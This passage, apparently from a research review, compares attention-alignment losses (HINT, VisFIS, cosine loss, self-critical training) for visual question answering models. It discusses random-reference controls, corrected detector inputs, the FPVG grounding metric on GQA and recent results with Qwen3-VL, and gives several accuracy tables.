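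The alignment objective lost 4.2 points with a random reference, which is the best evidence from VisFIS that an alignment loss can use the content of human annotations. On its own, with a correct reference, the objective raised UpDn's accuracy from 36.80% to 41.61%, more than any of the other three objectives. Ying and colleagues do not report alignment alone with a random reference, which would have been the closest match to the experiments on HINT.

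Higher accuracy did not require more human-like sensitivities. The alignment objective alone raised the rank correlation with the reference from 0.29 to 0.37, but the full method, which had the highest accuracy, lowered it to 0.23.

### Attention, gradients and hidden regions

Ying and colleagues also applied the same cosine loss to several measures of a region's importance, including attention weights, sensitivities and Expected Gradients, which averages gradients over inputs between the image and a baseline. They also tried leave-one-out, which hides one region and measures the change in the answer's score, and keep-one-in, which hides all the other regions instead. SHAP hides many random combinations of regions and estimates each region's effect from the results.

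The accuracy column below is for CLEVR-XAI validation questions with the same answer frequencies as in training. The last two columns give the drop in the model's confidence, in percentage points, when it receives only the regions that a measure ranks as most important, or everything except those regions. If the measure identifies the important regions well, the drop is small in the first case and large in the second.

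| Importance measure | Accuracy after training on it | Drop with only the top regions | Drop without the top regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 71.07% | 1.2 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity | 71.03% | 8.8 | 12.7 |
| Expected Gradients | 71.80% | 5.2 | 12.4 |
| Leave-one-out | 71.11% | −5.0 | 14.3 |
| Keep-one-in | 71.16% | −5.2 | 22.4 |
| SHAP | 71.18% | 17.1 | 2.9 |

With the same loss, training on attention weights and training on sensitivities gave nearly equal accuracy. This weakens the argument that HINT beat its attention version because gradients are the better target. The ranking loss may explain the difference instead. However, the table does not include tests with changed answer frequencies, where HINT's advantage appeared.

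Ying and colleagues also found that attention weights identified the important regions better than sensitivities did on all three datasets. Selvaraju and colleagues had found the reverse when they masked one region at a time. They computed rank correlation over all 36 regions, while Ying and colleagues tested the combined effect of the top regions. The models Ying and colleagues tested had also learned to cope with hidden regions during training.

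Keep-one-in was the best measure for identifying important regions, and much better than plain sensitivities. But using it in the full VisFIS objective gave 71.92% accuracy, compared with 72.55% for plain sensitivities.

How well importance scores describe a model's behaviour affects how to interpret their match with human annotations. Ying and colleagues analysed four million predictions on CLEVR-XAI. When the scores described the model's behaviour well, the model had about a 90% chance of answering correctly on questions with the closest match to the reference, and about a 12.5% chance on those with the worst match. When the scores described its behaviour poorly, the match had essentially no relationship with accuracy.

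### Relevant objects missing from the input

Reich and Schultz object to the negative results for a different reason. They argue that an alignment loss can only help if the regions it highlights contain the evidence, and object detectors often miss objects or misidentify them. In their GQA experiments, only 30% of the training questions had all the relevant content in the model's input. If the detector locates a banana but encodes it as a carrot, the loss trains the model to answer "banana" from features that represent a carrot.

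The usual rule for choosing relevant regions adds to the problem. It counts every detected box with an IoU above 0.5 with an annotated object as relevant, which gives an average of 5.4 relevant boxes per question. When Reich and Schultz also required the content to match, the average fell to 2.6, so more than half of the boxes marked as relevant contained something else.

To check content, Reich and Schultz described each detected object by its coordinates and word vectors for its name and attributes, because it is hard to tell what ordinary detector features represent. For corrected training, they fixed the descriptions of misidentified objects, added missing objects, and marked an object as relevant only if both its location and content matched. They left the test inputs uncorrected, but also reported accuracy on the questions for which the detector had found all the relevant content. In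 the test set with changed answer frequencies, these were about 42,000 of 161,000 questions.

They trained UpDn with four methods: HINT, self-critical training, VisFIS and a cosine loss between attention weights and the reference. The table gives percentage accuracy on the questions with complete visual input and changed answer frequencies. For the middle column, they trained with corrected objects but still selected the relevant ones by IoU alone.

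| Training | Standard | Corrected objects | Corrected objects and reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 55.92 | 62.54 | 62.54 |
| Cosine loss on attention | 55.25 | 63.99 | 66.17 |
| HINT | 54.83 | 63.43 | 64.17 |
| Self-critical | 56.13 | 63.92 | 64.34 |
| VisFIS | 57.60 | 66.40 | 68.84 |

Correcting the objects raised the baseline by 6.6 points without an alignment loss. No method added as much afterwards, so most of the improvement in the table comes from better training inputs.

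Correcting the objects and references did make the methods more useful. With standard training, the cosine loss and HINT lowered accuracy slightly, and self-critical training barely changed it. With the corrections, the gains over the baseline were 3.6 points for the cosine loss, 1.6 for HINT, 1.8 for self-critical training and 6.3 for VisFIS. On all test questions with changed answer frequencies, including those with missing evidence, the gains were smaller, from 1.1 points for HINT to 3.3 for VisFIS.

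Reich and Schultz did not test random references. The difference between the last two columns is a partial substitute, because only the reference changes. A more accurate reference added 2.2 points for the cosine loss and 2.4 for VisFIS, which is hard to explain if the losses merely make the model forget. It added 0.7 points for HINT and 0.4 for self-critical training. These differences are small enough to be chance, and Reich and Schultz don't report how much GQA results vary between training runs.

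Alignment losses do not always help, even when the input objects are correct. Reich and Schultz also trained UpDn on descriptions taken entirely from GQA's annotations, which contain no detector errors. The baseline scored 63.78%, and the four methods ranged from 62.52% to 64.52%. A model trained on such clean inputs may already learn which objects matter, so the alignment loss would have less to add.

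### Grounding after corrected training

To find out whether the models also used the right objects, Reich and Schultz measured Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding (FPVG), a score introduced by Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023) in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*. The model answers each question three times, first with all the objects, then with only the relevant ones, then with only the irrelevant ones. A question counts as well grounded if the second answer matches the first and the third differs from it. FPVG is the percentage of questions that are well grounded.

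The first answer does not have to be correct, so a model that answers "hot dog" because of the banana can count as well grounded. A model that ignores the image does well on the false sensitivity rate but scores zero on FPVG, because its answer never changes.

FPVG depends on complete annotations. If a question is about the colour of a football team's shirts and the annotation marks only one player, the other players count as "irrelevant" objects. A well-grounded model would then keep its answer and fail the test.

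On GQA with ordinary detector features, Reich and colleagues measured an FPVG of 25.44% for UpDn, 26.03% for HINT and 32.58% for VisFIS. HINT hardly changed grounding or accuracy. They also found that grounding matters more when answer frequencies change. On a smaller split of GQA with changed frequencies, their ratios of correct to incorrect answers imply that UpDn answered about 44% of well-grounded questions correctly, compared with 30% of the others. With unchanged frequencies, the figures were about 57% and 53%. This is only an association, since some questions may be easier both to ground and to answer.

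The next table gives FPVG for Reich and Schultz's models on the questions with complete visual input and changed answer frequencies. The test selects relevant objects either by location alone or by location and content.

| Training | Location, standard | Location, corrected | Location and content, standard | Location and content, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 25.32% | 31.03% | 12.92% | 17.35% |
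| Cosine loss on attention | 26.16% | 35.21% | 12.96% | 21.10% |
| HINT | 24.69% | 33.11% | 12.31% | 18.55% |
| Self-critical | 25.21% | 32.11% | 12.28% | 18.09% |
| VisFIS | 29.52% | 36.66% | 14.47% | 22.32% |

After corrected training, VisFIS and the cosine loss had the largest gains in both accuracy and FPVG. Better grounding is therefore a more credible explanation for their accuracy gains than it was on VQA-CP. But under the stricter matching rule, no model was well grounded on more than 23% of the questions.

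VisFIS has an advantage on FPVG because two of its objectives train the model on inputs similar to those FPVG uses. Its sufficiency objective rewards keeping the correct answer when only the relevant objects remain, and its uncertainty objective discourages confidence when those objects are removed. The cosine loss on attention doesn't train on such inputs, so the increase in FPVG it produces is more independent evidence of better grounding.

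Results on VQA-HAT were inconsistent. Compared with the corrected baseline, corrected training with the cosine loss raised UpDn's stricter FPVG from 8.37% to 15.25% but lowered its accuracy from 28.56% to 26.63%. The available object annotations cover only 80 kinds of object, while GQA's cover 1,702, and everyday questions often concern more than an object's identity. Reich and Schultz draw no firm conclusion from this dataset and recommend GQA for such tests.

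### What the comparison isolates

Reich and Schultz's experiments come closest to directly comparing alignment losses, because they keep the model, questions and annotations the same. HINT's ranking loss and self-critical training can be compared in these experiments, since both act on sensitivities. The two methods differed by less than 0.2 points after corrected training, which gives no reason to prefer either.

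The cosine loss scored two points higher than HINT, but it compares values instead of rank orders and acts on attention weights instead of sensitivities. Either difference could explain the result. The reference attention also changed form. Reich and Schultz's content matching labels each object as either fully relevant or irrelevant, so HINT has no graded order to learn among the relevant objects.

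The loss weights also complicate the comparison. Reich and Schultz adopted the weights that Ying and colleagues had chosen on CLEVR-XAI, and weights chosen for computer-generated scenes may not suit photographs. For UpDn, they were 0.001 for HINT and self-critical training and 1 for cosine alignment, though these numbers are not directly comparable because the losses have different scales.

On LXMERT, the corresponding weight for HINT and self-critical training was 0.000001. Self-critical training on corrected objects scored 70.00% with either matching rule, compared with 69.90% for the baseline, which suggests that the loss was too weak to have much effect. With the corrected reference, VisFIS scored 72.73% and HINT 67.66%, so whether HINT raised or lowered the score depended on the model.

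These experiments use IoU only to match detected objects with annotated ones, not as a training loss. No published study seems to have compared a ranking loss, the self-critical loss and an IoU loss on the same VQA model, so any ranking of the three would have to combine results from different models, references and tests.

### Controls in recent work

Random-reference controls are still uncommon in work from 2025 and 2026, and some of the closest examples measure attention instead of answers. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) trained an image model on human eye fixations and compared it with a version trained on fixations from the wrong images. The correct fixations made the model's attention more human-like on all five measures. This shows that the model learned from the link between image and fixations, but the study does not concern question answering.

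Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a related check on Qwen3-VL-8B in *VAttnPO*. Their reference is the model's own attention when it receives the correct answer. The model's attention was further from this reference when it generated wrong responses than when it generated correct ones. Shuffling the reference's patches, which keeps the values but changes their locations, nearly eliminated this difference. The difference therefore depends on where the model attends and not only on how concentrated its attention is. They measured an existing model and did not train one on the shuffled reference.

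Zhao and colleagues tried mismatched references as a control on medical scans. We can learn little about accuracy from this test, because the intended references had not improved accuracy either, so there was no gain to explain.

Jojic and colleagues provide the best recent evidence that the quality of the reference attention affects a model's answers. They trained Qwen3-VL 8B with a squared-error loss and compared labels from four automatic sources. They also measured the IoU between each source's labels and regions that people had marked for 50 questions. The training questions came from NaturalBench, and the other three benchmarks test whether the model can answer different questions. The table gives percentage accuracy.

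| Source of labels | IoU with human regions | NaturalBench | MMVP | POPE | BLINK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (answers only) | | 82.33 | 80.33 | 88.33 | 68.33 |
| VisCoT boxes | 0.20 | 80.84 | 79.67 | 87.78 | 65.83 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B boxes | 0.38 | 81.02 | 79.33 | 87.83 | 66.67 |
| Molmo2 boxes | 0.63 | 83.02 | 80.00 | 87.97 | 69.17 |
| Repainted segments | 0.74 | 85.80 | 80.67 | 88.71 | 70.83 |

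The two sources with the lowest overlap reduced accuracy on every benchmark, and the source with the highest overlap improved it on every one. If the loss had helped only by disturbing what the model had learned, poor labels should have worked about as well as good ones, as they did on VQA-CP. However, the comparison has no random labels, and the sources differ in more than their overlap with human explanations. The repainted segments have exact outlines, while the others are boxes, and the 50 questions were all ones where the repainting method had found a region.
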